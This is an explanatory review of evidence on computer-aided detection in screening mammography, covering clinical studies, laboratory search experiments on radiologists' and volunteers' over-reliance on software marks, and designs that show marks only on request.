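Clinics were slow to buy CAD. In 2001, three years after the first approval, radiologists used it on fewer than 5% of screening mammograms, according to Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*. Congress then required Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, to cover CAD, and in 2002 the agency that runs Medicare raised the payment. By 2008 radiologists used CAD on 74% of Medicare screening mammograms, though Masud and colleagues also cite an analysis that put the share at 33% in 2008–2009. Among 5.2 million mammograms recorded by a consortium of registries, the share that were digital and read with CAD rose from 5% in 2003 to 83% in 2012.

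Medicare paid about $7 per examination for CAD, and many private insurers paid more than $20. Lehman and colleagues put the total at over $400 million a year. Insurers paid nothing extra for a second human reader. Masud and colleagues describe a survey of 257 radiologists in which 74% thought double reading improved cancer detection and only 55% thought CAD did. Yet 72% did not use double reading for screening.

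The software is harder to study because clinics adopted it before anyone had large-scale results from practice. As it spread, the clinics still reading mammograms without it became a smaller and less typical comparison group.

### Counting cancers before and after the marks appear

Freer and Ulissey found one of the largest benefits on record from computer-aided detection in a 2001 study of 12,860 women. Freer, who directed a breast centre in Plano, Texas, called the result unprecedented for a new technology, CancerNetwork reported. The radiologist read each mammogram and recorded a decision, then looked at the software's marks and recorded a second decision.

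The radiologists found 41 cancers on first reading. The marks led them to eight more, an increase of 19.5%. The recall rate rose from 6.5% to 7.7%, which amounted to about 19 additional recalls for each additional cancer. The share of cancers at an early stage rose from 73% to 78%.

According to Nover and colleagues, the software marked 40 of the 49 cancers. Eight of those were found only after the radiologists saw the marks, so the 41 they had already found must have included 32 marked cancers and nine unmarked ones. The radiologists therefore found every unmarked cancer in the total without help, but the total left out any cancer that both they and the software missed, because the woman was not recalled.

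The same gap in the count could hide harm from a hastier first look. Suppose the radiologists would have found 51 cancers if they had never had CAD, but because they expect marks, they search faster and overlook ten. The software marks eight of those ten, which the radiologists then find, but they still miss the other two. The study would record 41 cancers before the marks and 49 after, as Freer and Ulissey did, even though CAD had delayed two women's diagnoses. There is no evidence in the published figures that this happened in Texas, but the figures would be the same if it had.

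In a study of five radiologists described by Masud and colleagues, reviewing the marks added an average of 23 seconds per case, or 19%. A radiologist in a busy clinic who has to finish the same number of cases each day might make up that time by shortening the first look.

Studying more cases does not solve the problem. *Screening mammograms*, by Morton, Whaley and colleagues, used the same sequence of decisions on 21,349 mammograms, and its radiologists also knew during their first readings that they would see the software's marks afterward.

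### Clinics before and after they bought the software

In *Changes in breast cancer detection and mammography recall rates*, Gur, Sumkin and colleagues (2004) compared mammograms read with and without CAD by 24 radiologists in an academic practice in Pittsburgh. The radiologists read 56,432 mammograms without the software, expecting no marks, and 59,139 with it. Recall rates were similar, and the radiologists found about 3.5 cancers per 1,000 examinations either way.

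This comparison would reflect any cancers that radiologists missed because expecting marks had made them careless. But each group of mammograms contained only about 200 detected cancers, too few to rule out a 10% change in either direction. Suppose 15% of those cancers, about 30, were of the kind the software leaves unmarked. If CAD had made radiologists miss a quarter of them, the total would have fallen by seven or eight, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

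A 2007 study by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and colleagues covered a wider range of clinics, with 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities in Colorado, New Hampshire and Washington, according to NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007). Seven of the facilities began using CAD during the study.

| At the seven facilities | Before CAD | After CAD |
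|---|---|---|
| Recall rate | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |

The changes in recalls, specificity and biopsies were statistically significant, but the changes in sensitivity and cancer detection were not. Radiologists seem to have become more willing to recall women. In the simple bell-curve model, loosening the recall threshold enough to lower specificity from 90.2% to 87.2% would raise sensitivity from 80.4% to about 84%, which matches the observed change. On these figures, radiologists could have achieved the same gain without the software by recalling more women.

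Relying on the absence of marks should lower sensitivity, so the result does not directly support the idea that radiologists did this. It does little to rule the idea out either, because radiologists at these facilities used CAD on the mammograms of only 156 women with cancer. If the software left one in five of those cancers unmarked, and sensitivity for them fell by 7.3 percentage points as it did in Taplin's reader study, radiologists would have missed two more cancers.

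Diagnostic Imaging reported that prominent radiologists mostly rejected the study's design and conclusions but shared the worry that colleagues were misusing the software. Carol Lee, who chaired the American College of Radiology's breast imaging commission, said that "nobody knows how widespread misuse is".

Fenton's group repeated the study in 2011 with 1.6 million mammograms from 90 facilities, 25 of which used CAD. At the facilities that adopted it, specificity fell only from 91.9% to 91.4%, and sensitivity did not change, according to NEJM Clinician. The much larger fall in the first study may therefore have been limited to its seven early adopters. The researchers suggested that CAD might do worse in practice than in trials because radiologists follow the instructions less strictly, Diagnostic Imaging reported. Those instructions would include reading the whole mammogram before looking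 at the marks, but the researchers had no record of who did so.

Results from routine practice were mixed. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* (2008) describes Gromet's review of 231,221 mammograms, which found that single readers had higher sensitivity with CAD, with a small increase in recalls. Differences between clinics may explain some of the disagreement between studies, since a radiologist who rarely overlooks anything has less to gain from the marks.

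### The same radiologists with and without CAD

Lehman and colleagues collected the largest set of digital mammograms, 625,625 examinations from 66 facilities between 2003 and 2009. They linked the radiologists' assessments to cancer registries, which recorded 3,159 breast cancers within a year of screening and before the next mammogram. Of the 271 radiologists, 82 always used CAD, 82 never used it, and 107 used it for only some examinations.

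| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| **All 271 radiologists** | | |
| Mammograms | 495,818 | 129,807 |
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| **The 107 who did both** | | |
| Mammograms | 337,572 | 45,990 |
| Sensitivity | 83.3% | 89.6% |
| Specificity | 90.7% | 89.6% |

Across all the radiologists, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Excluding each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the results, so inexperience with the software does not explain the lack of benefit.

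Among the 107 radiologists, sensitivity was a statistically significant 6.3 percentage points lower with CAD. This comparison comes closest to a clinical test of reliance on marks because it compares the same radiologists with and without CAD, which limits the effect of differences in skill. Reliance on marks would also be expected to lower sensitivity. Lehman, who had worked with Taplin on the 2006 reader study, cited that study's results on unmarked cancers when discussing the finding.

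A stricter recall threshold explains little of the difference in sensitivity. Specificity was 1.1 percentage points higher with CAD, and in the bell-curve model, a threshold strict enough to raise specificity that much would lower sensitivity only from 89.6% to about 88.4%.

Reliance would have to be very strong to account for the rest. By the net-effect formula, if the software marked 85% of cancers and did not improve sensitivity for them, sensitivity for unmarked cancers would have to fall by 42 percentage points to lower overall sensitivity by 6.3 points. If it marked 75%, as one product did in Cole's reader study, the fall would have to be 25 points. The 7.3-point loss in Taplin's study would lower overall sensitivity by only one or two points.

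The estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect of that size. Lehman and colleagues reported an odds ratio of 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97), meaning that the odds of recalling a woman with cancer were about half as high with CAD. Starting from a sensitivity of 89.6%, the limits of that interval correspond to falls of 18 and 0.3 percentage points.

The imprecision comes from the unaided readings. The whole study had 4.9 cancers per 1,000 unaided mammograms. At that rate, the 107 radiologists' 45,990 unaided readings would have included about 225 cancers, or about two per radiologist, and a difference of 6.3 percentage points would amount to about 14 women. Half of these radiologists used CAD for at least 93% of their mammograms, so a minority who often worked without it must have done most of the unaided readings. Lehman and colleagues advised caution because this was a subgroup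 analysis.

### Differences in women, years and clinics

The same radiologists read mammograms with and without CAD, but the mammograms came from different women. In the full study, 73.0% of the mammograms read with CAD came from women screened about a year earlier, compared with 57.5% of those read without it. Cancers are harder to catch in recently screened women because many of the obvious ones were found at the previous examination. Without CAD, radiologists recalled 84% of the cancers in women screened a year earlier and 91% in those screened two years earlier.

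Based on the published counts, unaided sensitivity would have been about 86.6% instead of 87.3% if the women in the unaided group had been screened as recently as those in the CAD group. That difference accounts for about a third of the two-point gap in the full study. Lehman and colleagues adjusted for time since the last mammogram in both comparisons, so timing should not explain the larger gap among the 107 radiologists. Still, an ordinary difference between groups of women can change sensitivity about as much as one would expect from reliance on marks.

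Other differences are harder to adjust for. Lehman and colleagues acknowledged that radiologists may have chosen CAD for the more difficult mammograms. Dense breast tissue can also hide tumours, but the records lacked a density rating for 40% of the mammograms read without CAD and 14% of those read with it. The model for the 107 radiologists did not include density.

The analysis did not account for the year or the facility either. If a radiologist's clinic bought CAD in 2006, the unaided readings came from earlier years than the aided ones, and equipment or staffing could have changed. Some radiologists worked at one site with CAD and another without, and those sites may have differed in whether earlier mammograms were available for comparison or in how rushed the radiologists were.

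The radiologists who never switched give a rough idea of how large such differences can be. If cancer was equally common in each group's mammograms, subtracting the figures for the 107 from the totals implies a sensitivity of about 89% for radiologists who always used CAD and 86% for those who never did. The CAD users' higher sensitivity can't safely be attributed to the software, since these were different people in different clinics, but it is a good reason not to attribute the whole 6.3-point drop with CAD among the 107 to the software.

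### More early cancers and no more invasive ones

Registries record each cancer's type but not whether CAD marked it. Ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells are still confined to the milk ducts, often appears on a mammogram as microcalcifications, which CAD marks very reliably. Invasive cancers more often appear as masses, which CAD marks less reliably. If the marks draw attention towards what CAD detects well, radiologists using it should find more DCIS and perhaps fewer invasive cancers.

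| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | Without CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|
| DCIS, Fenton's seven facilities | 1.17 | 1.57 |
| DCIS, Lehman and colleagues | 0.95 | 1.19 |
| Invasive, Fenton's seven facilities | 2.98 | 2.63 |
| Invasive, Lehman and colleagues | 3.05 | 2.91 |

Both studies show this pattern, but only the increase in DCIS in the Lehman study was statistically significant. The decreases in invasive cancer could easily be due to chance. Cancer type is also a crude substitute for knowing where the marks were, because the software marks most invasive cancers too.

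The extra DCIS did not raise measured sensitivity. An overlooked DCIS seldom causes symptoms within a year, so it is rarely recorded as a miss, and measured sensitivity for DCIS is high whether or not radiologists use CAD. Some DCIS would never become dangerous, so finding more of it is a less certain benefit than finding more invasive cancer.

### One reader with CAD against two readers

Double reading was already standard in Britain, so researchers there could compare it to single reading with CAD. Fiona Gilbert led the second Computer Aided Detection Evaluation Trial (CADET II), which enrolled 31,057 women at three English screening centres in 2006 and 2007. Its main report is *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008). The researchers randomly assigned women to double reading, to single reading with CAD, or to both, in a ratio of 1:1:28. AuntMinnie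 (2008) reported that the 27 readers used version 8.1 of the ImageChecker.

Nearly all the evidence comes from the group whose mammograms were read both ways. Double reading led to recall for 199 of this group's 227 cancers, and single reading with CAD for 198. Readers using CAD recalled slightly more women overall, 3.9% compared with 3.4% with double reading. The two smaller groups had only 12 and 8 cancers, too few to compare.

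The result is reassuring about replacing a second reader with software, but less informative about reliance on marks, because nobody measured how the single readers would have done without CAD. As in the Texas study, the count of 227 cancers also leaves out any that both procedures missed, so both sensitivities are too high.

The two procedures detected nearly the same number of cancers, but not always in the same women. Both led to the recall of 170 women with cancer. Another 29 were recalled only after double reading, and another 28 only after single reading with CAD.

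Experienced radiologists later reviewed the original mammograms, classified each cancer by its main feature, and checked whether the software had marked it.

| Main feature | Share of cancers | Marked by the software |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 66% | 87% |
| Microcalcifications | 25% | 100% |
| Distortion of the breast tissue | 6% | 50% |
| Asymmetric density | 3% | 80% |

Double reading caught more of the distortions, in which the normal pattern of tissue looks pulled out of shape without a distinct lump. Single reading with CAD caught more of the asymmetric densities, areas that look denser in one breast than the other. The two did about equally well on masses and microcalcifications. Cancers that only double reading caught tended to be in women with denser breasts.

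Readers using CAD did worse than pairs of readers on distortions, half of which the software missed. This is consistent with readers relying on the marks. However, they would have done worse even if the marks had no effect on how they searched, because a second reader can notice a distortion that the first overlooked, even when the software would not have marked it. There were also only about 14 distortions, of which about seven were unmarked.

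In the British trial, one reader using CAD matched two readers, but at a higher estimated cost. A cost analysis of the trial, cited by Masud and colleagues, estimated that replacing the second reader with CAD would cost an extra £227 per 1,000 women at high-volume centres and £590 at low-volume ones, including equipment, training and further tests.

### Why missed cancers have no record of marks

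Screening registries are designed to record whether a radiologist recalled a woman and whether she later had cancer. Lehman and colleagues also knew whether the radiologist had used CAD on each mammogram, while Fenton's 2007 data recorded only whether the facility was using it that month. Neither study had data on where CAD placed its marks, so neither could show which missed cancers were unmarked.

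Recovering that information takes a lot of work. Someone has to retrieve the old mammogram and the software's output, which could be a sheet of paper with the early systems. If the output is gone, they can run the software again, but a newer version may place different marks. A radiologist who knows where the tumour appeared then has to find the same place on the earlier images and decide whether anything was visible. Some of these cancers grew between screens, so the earlier images don't show them.

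Researchers would need the same information for the cancers that radiologists found and for those on mammograms read without CAD. In the Lehman study, they would have to review 456 missed cancers, 375 of them on mammograms read with CAD, and the 2,703 cancers that radiologists found.

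## Laboratory search experiments with volunteers

Screening registries cover millions of mammograms but don't record where the software placed its marks. Psychologists instead recruit untrained volunteers, usually students, to search images in which the researchers have placed every target and mark.

Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017), in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, explain why they did not use radiologists. Experiments in which cancer is as rare as in screening take a very long time. Even if 2% of images contain a cancer, each person has to view 5,000 images to see 100 cancers, and few radiologists could spare the time. Inserting known cancers into a clinic's ordinary work is also slow, because researchers can add only a few without disrupting the service. Evans and colleagues needed six months to insert 50. Ethical rules also limit how much researchers can interfere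 with reading in a clinic, whereas in a laboratory they can make the software wrong as often as they like. They can also leave targets unmarked at random, as the Pittsburgh group did.

### Why people miss rare targets

People miss a target more often when it seldom appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with volunteers who looked for a tool in pictures of overlapping, semi-transparent objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and up to 30% when only 1% did.

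Kunar and colleagues review several explanations for why people miss more targets when targets are rare. Some misses happen because people get used to pressing the "absent" key and press it by mistake, but the effect persists when volunteers can correct these mistakes. People also answer faster when targets are rare, but making them slow down does not remove the effect. In an eye-tracking study by Rich and colleagues, most misses of rare targets happened because the person stopped searching before looking at the target. People also demand stronger evidence before they report a rare target. Wolfe and Van Wert combined these last two explanations in a model in which rarity makes people stop searching sooner and apply a stricter decision threshold to each item they inspect.

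Evidence is mixed on whether radiologists miss more abnormalities when abnormalities are rare. Evans and colleagues found this effect among readers doing their ordinary screening work. Gur's group in Pittsburgh varied how common abnormalities such as nodules and rib fractures were, and found little effect. But they measured the area under the ROC curve, which does not change if readers only become stricter about calling a case abnormal, so the two results may not conflict.

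### Marks and the area people search

In 2012, Trafton Drew and colleagues tracked volunteers' eyes as they searched for a letter T among letter Ls. Volunteers who saw marks from simulated detection software spent much more time on the marked areas and searched the rest of the image less completely. They found more of the marked targets and fewer of the unmarked ones. Drew told AuntMinnie in *CAD may lead to incomplete searching of images* that the two effects roughly cancelled out, even though the researchers had designed the software to be as good as a commercial product.

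Searching less of an image can be reasonable. If a mark leads someone straight to the target, they have no reason to look at the rest. The evidence of harm is the drop in detection of unmarked targets, and eye tracking suggests that search errors caused some of that drop. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) reports that radiologists using current AI also look less at the rest of the breast, although their accuracy improved.

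Half the images in the early work contained a target. In *Worse in real life*, Drew, Guthrie and Reback (2020) repeated the letter task with rarer targets, again tracking eye movements. Thirty students searched with and without marks, in blocks where either 50% or 10% of the images contained a T, as AuntMinnie reported in *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography*. Students were substantially less likely to find a T that the software had left unmarked, and this effect was larger when targets were rare. Drew and colleagues suggested that people who expect the software to mark most targets become stricter about accepting anything unmarked as a target.

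Drew and colleagues tested a way to avoid this problem with 31 new students. The software's result now appeared as text, and only after the student had selected a region. Students no longer missed more unmarked targets than they did when searching unaided, and there was a small overall benefit when targets were rare. This fits the suggested explanation, because students picked out a doubtful spot before they could see that it had no mark. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* points out that Drew and colleagues compared each display only with unaided searching. In Kunar's own later experiments, participants missed fewer targets when marks appeared after a first search than when they were there from the start.

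### Right and wrong marks on mammograms

At the University of Warwick, Kunar and colleagues replaced the letters with mammograms. They pasted pictures of masses onto normal mammograms and taught volunteers to recognise the masses. The volunteers then had up to 10 seconds per image to press one key if a mass was present and another if it was absent. Each of the five experiments had 24 volunteers.

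The first two experiments used a single picture of a cancer, pasted in different places. The first had no marks, and the second used a red box as the mark. Of every 100 cancers in the second experiment, 60 were inside the box, 20 were on images where the box was somewhere else, and 20 were on images with no box. About 24% of the normal images also had a box. The remaining experiments used four cancers and four benign masses, and volunteers had to report both kinds and say whether each was cancer or benign.

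The table gives the share of cancers that volunteers missed. In the experiments with eight masses, the frequency includes benign masses as well as cancers.

| Targets | Images with a target | Experiment without marks | Cancer inside the box | Box elsewhere | No box on the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cancer | 50% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| One cancer | 2% | 10.2% | 5.6% | 14.8% | 25.8% |
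| Eight masses | 50% | 8.5% | 2.1% | 24.8% | 13.5% |
| Eight masses | 4% | 20.0% | 3.0% | 24.4% | 16.3% |

Correct marks helped in every row. The clearest harm is in the second row, where volunteers missed 25.8% of the rare cancers on images without a box, compared with 10.2% in the experiment with no marks (p = 0.01). The rise to 14.8% when the box was elsewhere could easily be due to chance.

The overall miss rate, weighted by how common the three kinds of cancer were, was 11.5% with marks and 10.2% without. As in the British trial, the average changed little while the results for marked and unmarked cancers changed in opposite directions.

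The comparison is imperfect, though, because the second experiment used different volunteers, who looked at 5,000 images over five sessions in the 2% condition, while the first group had looked at 1,000. Boredom or habit could have caused some of the extra misses. The second group dismissed normal images without a box in an average of 0.67 seconds, compared with 0.93 seconds for normal images in the first group, which may reflect trust in the software or just more practice.

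### Marks make unmarked cancers rarer still

The low-prevalence effect may explain why volunteers were so likely to miss cancers in images without a box. In the 2% condition, 1,250 images had a box, and 80 of them (6.4%) contained a cancer. Of the 3,750 images without a box, only 20 (about 0.5%) did. Cancer was therefore about a quarter as common in images without a box as in the condition as a whole.

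A cancer outside the box was less surprising than a cancer on an image with no box. It appeared in 1.6% of images with a box, three times as often as cancers appeared on images without one, and volunteers missed fewer of them. When half the images contained a cancer, the two situations were about equally common (19% and 21%), and so were the misses (2.5% and 1.7%).

Better software leaves fewer cancers unmarked, but if this is how the harm arises, it also makes people more likely to miss each unmarked cancer, because images without marks are so rarely abnormal.

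The experiments with eight masses do not fit this account. When cancers were rare, they were again nearly three times as common outside the box as on images with no box, yet volunteers missed more of those outside the box (24.4% against 16.3%). Volunteers who had the software also missed slightly fewer of the rare cancers on images without a box than the group who never had marks (16.3% against 20.0%), although Kunar and colleagues conclude that both kinds of software error caused more misses than having no software.

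Guessing makes these figures harder to interpret. In the eight-mass experiment with rare targets, volunteers reported a mass on 47% of the normal images that had a box and 32% of those that did not, compared with 13% in the experiment without marks. The researchers used case scoring, so volunteers did not have to point to what they had seen. If they overlooked a cancer but pressed "present" because of something harmless in the box, the researchers counted a success.

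A rough correction for guessing assumes that volunteers who overlooked a cancer answered "present" as often as they did on similar normal images. On that assumption, they overlooked about 46% of the rare cancers when the box was elsewhere, 24% when there was no box, and 23% in the experiment without marks. These figures are only approximate because false alarms varied greatly between volunteers. Still, they suggest that misplaced boxes caused most of the increase in overlooked cancers in this harder task, and that missing boxes contributed little or nothing.

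Perhaps people who had to keep eight masses in mind found it easier to judge whatever was in the box than to search the whole breast. Kunar and colleagues offer a similar explanation, which would also explain why the low-prevalence effect disappeared in this experiment. Volunteers with marks missed almost as many cancers when half the images contained a mass as when 4% did. To check that habits from the long, low-prevalence sessions had not carried over, the researchers ran the 50% condition by itself with another 24 people. Miss rates were still high, at 17.7% with the box elsewhere and 14.6% with no box.

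Misplaced boxes also seemed to affect how volunteers classified what they found. They correctly identified 60% of the cancers they reported when the box was elsewhere, compared with 74% when there was no box. Kunar and colleagues suggest that volunteers took being outside the box as a sign that a mass was benign. That would matter a lot in a clinic, where readers often see a cancer and dismiss it. But some volunteers had probably never noticed the cancer and were classifying normal tissue inside the box.

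### Warning people about the software

Kunar's group then tested whether a warning would reduce over-reliance, their term for missing more cancers and raising more false alarms when the software is wrong. They ran three experiments with 40 volunteers each. Half of the volunteers read a favourable description of the marks and half an unfavourable one. The software correctly marked 60% of the masses, as before.

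Giving volunteers a mildly favourable or unfavourable description of the marks made no difference, although the unfavourable one mentioned that marks could cause people to miss a cancer. The researchers then strengthened both descriptions, urging one group to use the marks and telling the other to ignore them because they were often wrong. When half the images had cancer, the warned group missed fewer cancers than the other group if the mark was in the wrong place, and no more if it was in the right place. When only 10% of images had cancer, the warning reduced false alarms but not missed cancers.

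These results are weak evidence that warnings help. The reduction in misses was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and it disappeared in the condition closer to screening. Everyone in these experiments had marks, and one group had read strong encouragement, so the encouragement may explain the difference as much as the warning does. The warning also did not reduce misses on images without a box, perhaps because people told to ignore the marks don't realise that they should also ignore the absence of a mark.

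Even the warned volunteers did better when the box was right and worse when it was wrong. The researchers attribute this to attention capture, in which a bright object draws the eye whether or not the person wants to look at it. If so, telling people to ignore the marks would have a limited effect. But the volunteers may also have chosen to use the boxes. In the experiment where half the images contained a cancer, about 57% of the boxes had one inside, so anyone who noticed this had good reason to consider them despite the instruction.

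Kunar, Montana and Watson (2024), in *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*, found that giving users more information about the software led to worse decisions.

### A message in place of a mark

If over-reliance depends on bright marks capturing attention, it should disappear when nothing is drawn on the image. Patterson and Kunar (2024) tested this in *The message matters* by putting a short message beside the mammogram. The message gave no location, so it could not draw the eye to one part of the breast. It also could not cover tissue or disrupt the reader's first impression of the whole image, two other problems that the researchers associate with marks.

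In each of four experiments, between 36 and 39 volunteers looked at 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a cancer. The software classified two-thirds of the images correctly, flagging 20 of the 30 cancers and 90 of the 270 normal images.

| Experiment | Volunteers | Message on flagged images | Message on the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | "Cancer Present" | None |
| 2 | 39 | "Cancer Likely" | None |
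| 3 | 38 | "Cancer Present" | "Cancer Absent" |
| 4 | 36 | "Cancer Likely" | "Cancer Not Likely" |

Across the four experiments, volunteers missed more of the cancers that the software had failed to flag, and raised more false alarms on normal images that it had flagged. No group in this study had marks on the images, so over-reliance can occur without attention capture. Attention capture may still add to the problem when marks are present, but the size of any extra effect is unknown.

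The volunteers were much less willing to report a cancer on images the software had not flagged, but their overall ability to tell cancer from normal tissue was about the same with and without a flag. Some reluctance was justified, since 18% of the flagged images contained a cancer, compared with 5% of the others.

Telling volunteers that an image is clear seems to be worse than showing no message. They missed more cancers when every image had a message than when only the suspicious ones did, and the difference in misses between flagged and unflagged cancers was larger. They missed the fewest cancers overall with the first design, which showed a definite message on suspicious images and nothing on the rest. False alarms did not differ between the designs. These comparisons matter for current products that give every examination a score or a risk category, because a low score is closer to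 "Cancer Absent" than to no message.

One of the four experiments produced the opposite result. When some images carried the message "Cancer Likely" and the rest had no message, volunteers missed more of the flagged cancers than the unflagged ones. Patterson and Kunar considered whether the vaguer wording had led people to second-guess the software, but the same wording had no such effect in the fourth experiment, and they could not explain the result.

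There was also no condition without software, so it is unknown how many of the unflagged cancers volunteers would have found alone. The researchers had pasted the cancers in themselves, so the unflagged ones should not have been harder to see, but a gap in detection between flagged and unflagged cancers could still mean that the missing flags did harm, that the correct flags helped, or both.

Software that rates an image without marking locations may also lose much of the benefit of marks. Sabo and Sarno (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Use of Computer-aided Detection Systems*, had 50 students look for a T among Ls in mock tomosynthesis images with 13 layers. Students who saw circles around likely targets found far more targets than students without software, and finished about 17 seconds sooner. Those who got only a written rating for the image did no better than those without software.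 Each of the five groups had only about ten students.

### From students to radiologists

Patterson and Kunar argue that volunteers are a fair guide to radiologists because everyone searches images in basically the same way. Some evidence supports this. Radiologists in Taplin's study also did worse on unmarked cancers, and Kunar and colleagues cite research from other fields in which experienced operators became complacent about automation just as novices did. It is reasonable to conclude that marks can make people miss unmarked targets, even when the searchers are diligent and the marks are well drawn. The experiments are a poor guide to how large this effect is in the clinic, because nearly everything that determines its size was different in the laboratory.

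The volunteers usually spent one to two seconds on each picture, whereas radiologists in the reading-time study that Masud and colleagues describe took about two minutes per case, with several views to compare. Volunteers also saw the same few masses repeatedly. The experiment with the largest loss on unmarked images used only one picture of a cancer, so the result may not hold for a fainter tumour or one with a different shape, however many volunteers took part.

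Experience might protect radiologists from missing unmarked cancers. Patterson and Kunar cite work by Hupse and colleagues suggesting that experienced radiologists interact with CAD less than their junior colleagues do. Radiologists are probably also more motivated to keep searching than students, who harm no patient when they miss a cancer pasted into an image. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes experiments from 2025 in which volunteers searched mammograms, 4% of which contained a cancer. Greater motivation reduced the volunteers' tendency to miss these rare cancers. Volunteers' miss rates may therefore exaggerate the problem for radiologists.

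People usually become less willing to report a target when targets are rare, but *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a 2025 study of experts and novices looking for cancerous blood cells, describes earlier work in which rarity made people more willing. When people do not know beforehand how rare targets are, the direction of the effect can depend on whether they learn after each image if they were right. Radiologists know that cancer is rare, but they may not find out about a miss for years. The Warwick volunteers also got no feedback during the main task, so the experiments resemble screening in that respect.

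Targets were also much more common in the experiments than cancer is in screening. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) point out in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that the frequency of cancer in screening is well below 1%. The volunteers' targets appeared on at least 2% of images and often on 10% or more. Since Drew and colleagues found greater harm when targets were rarer, the experiments may understate the harm.

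The simulated software was much less accurate than current products. In the Warwick experiments, it correctly marked 60% of the masses when it used boxes and flagged 67% of the cancers when it used messages. Wickens and Dixon, in a review that Kunar and colleagues cite, concluded that people do worse with automation that is right less than about 70% of the time than with no automation. An AI system that marks 90% of cancers leaves a quarter as many unmarked as the Warwick boxes did, but its users also have better reason to trust it. None of these experiments varied the software's accuracy to test whether having fewer unmarked cancers matters more than the added trust.

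## Showing marks only after a search or on request

If marks draw a reader's eye away from the rest of the breast, keeping them off the screen during the search should help. Early systems came with an instruction to read the mammogram before looking at the marks, but nothing made readers follow it. Software can instead withhold every mark until the reader has recorded a decision, or show a mark only where the reader clicks.

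These designs differ in which kinds of error they could prevent.

| | Marks from the start | Marks after a first search | Marks only where the reader clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can false marks distract from the first search? | Yes | No | Only at spots the reader clicks |
| Can a mark reveal a cancer the reader overlooked? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can the reader leave part of the search to the software? | Yes | Yes, by expecting marks later | No |
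| Can a missing mark persuade the reader to dismiss a finding? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### The click-to-query system from Nijmegen

Researchers at Radboud University in Nijmegen, the Netherlands, built a system that shows marks only on request. They reasoned that misinterpretation causes many more missed cancers than oversight, as Nico Karssemeijer told a 2008 conference covered in AuntMinnieEurope's *Interactive use of mammo CAD may improve mass detection*. A reader who has already seen the cancer needs help judging it, and marks elsewhere on the image only distract.

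*Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* (Samulski et al., 2010) describes a system that analyses the mammogram in advance and stores every region that scores above a threshold. The reader opens the case without marks and clicks on anything suspicious. If a stored region lies there, its outline appears with a malignancy score, coloured from yellow for low suspicion to red for high. Otherwise, nothing appears. The reader cannot display all the marks at once.

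Because most false marks stay hidden, the researchers could set a low threshold. They allowed an average of two false regions per image, about four times the number clinical products usually allow for masses.

The researchers tested the system on 120 Dutch screening cases, 40 of which contained a malignant mass that the original readers had missed but was visible in hindsight. Four screening radiologists and five non-radiologists with experience of reading mammograms read every case twice, once with the system and once without. They marked the location of each finding and rated it from 0 to 100. The researchers calculated each reader's average sensitivity across false-positive rates from 0 to 10%, the range in which screening radiologists usually work. This comparison holds the false-positive rate constant, so a shift in the decision threshold cannot explain a gain in sensitivity.

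| Average sensitivity | Unaided | With marks on request | Reader's and software's scores combined by formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four radiologists | 24.9% | 29.3% | 32.7% |
| Five non-radiologists | 25.2% | 39.2% | 33.0% |
| All nine | 25.1% | 34.8% | 32.9% |

The overall rise from 25.1% to 34.8%, or about four more of the 40 cancers, was statistically significant (p = 0.012). Most of the rise came from the non-radiologists. Three of the four radiologists improved and one got worse. Their average gain was 4.4 points, but with only four readers this could be chance. The non-radiologists had also practised on 60 cases, compared with 10 to 30 for the radiologists, so they may have been better at using the system.

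Reading time barely changed, at 84.7 seconds per case unaided and 85.9 seconds with the system. When only the radiologists were counted, reading took about 3 seconds longer with the system, a statistically significant difference.

### On request or after a first search

In *Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography*, Hupse, Samulski and colleagues (2013) compared marks shown on request with ordinary marks. Nine screening radiologists and three radiology residents read 200 digital cases twice. Eighty cases had cancer, including 17 that screening had missed. In one reading, the readers recorded their findings before and after switching on all the marks. In the other, they could query individual spots.

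The researchers measured the area under the part of an ROC curve with false-positive rates from 0 to 20%, counting a cancer as found only if the reader located it. The average was 0.57 for unaided reading. This average stayed the same after ordinary marks appeared and rose to 0.62 with marks on request (p = 0.009 compared with unaided reading).

The gain may have come from the scores shown with the marks rather than from hiding the marks until requested. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts*, the ordinary marks were outlines without scores, while each mark shown on request had a score. Readers using marks on request therefore had more information as well as fewer distractions, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Hupse and colleagues also took their unaided results from the first look in the session with ordinary marks. As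 in other sequential studies, readers could have performed worse on that first look because they expected marks, which would exaggerate the gain.

The benefit varied widely between the 12 readers. Health Imaging's *Asking for help* reported that those with more experience did better than the others unaided and gained little or nothing from the system.

### Cancers that nobody clicks on

Readers will not click on a cancer they never notice, so the Nijmegen system cannot alert them to it, which is what CAD was invented to do. Samulski and colleagues found that, of the 41 regions where the software had correctly detected a cancer, the average reader neither clicked on nor reported five (12%). The average for radiologists was 6.5 (16%).

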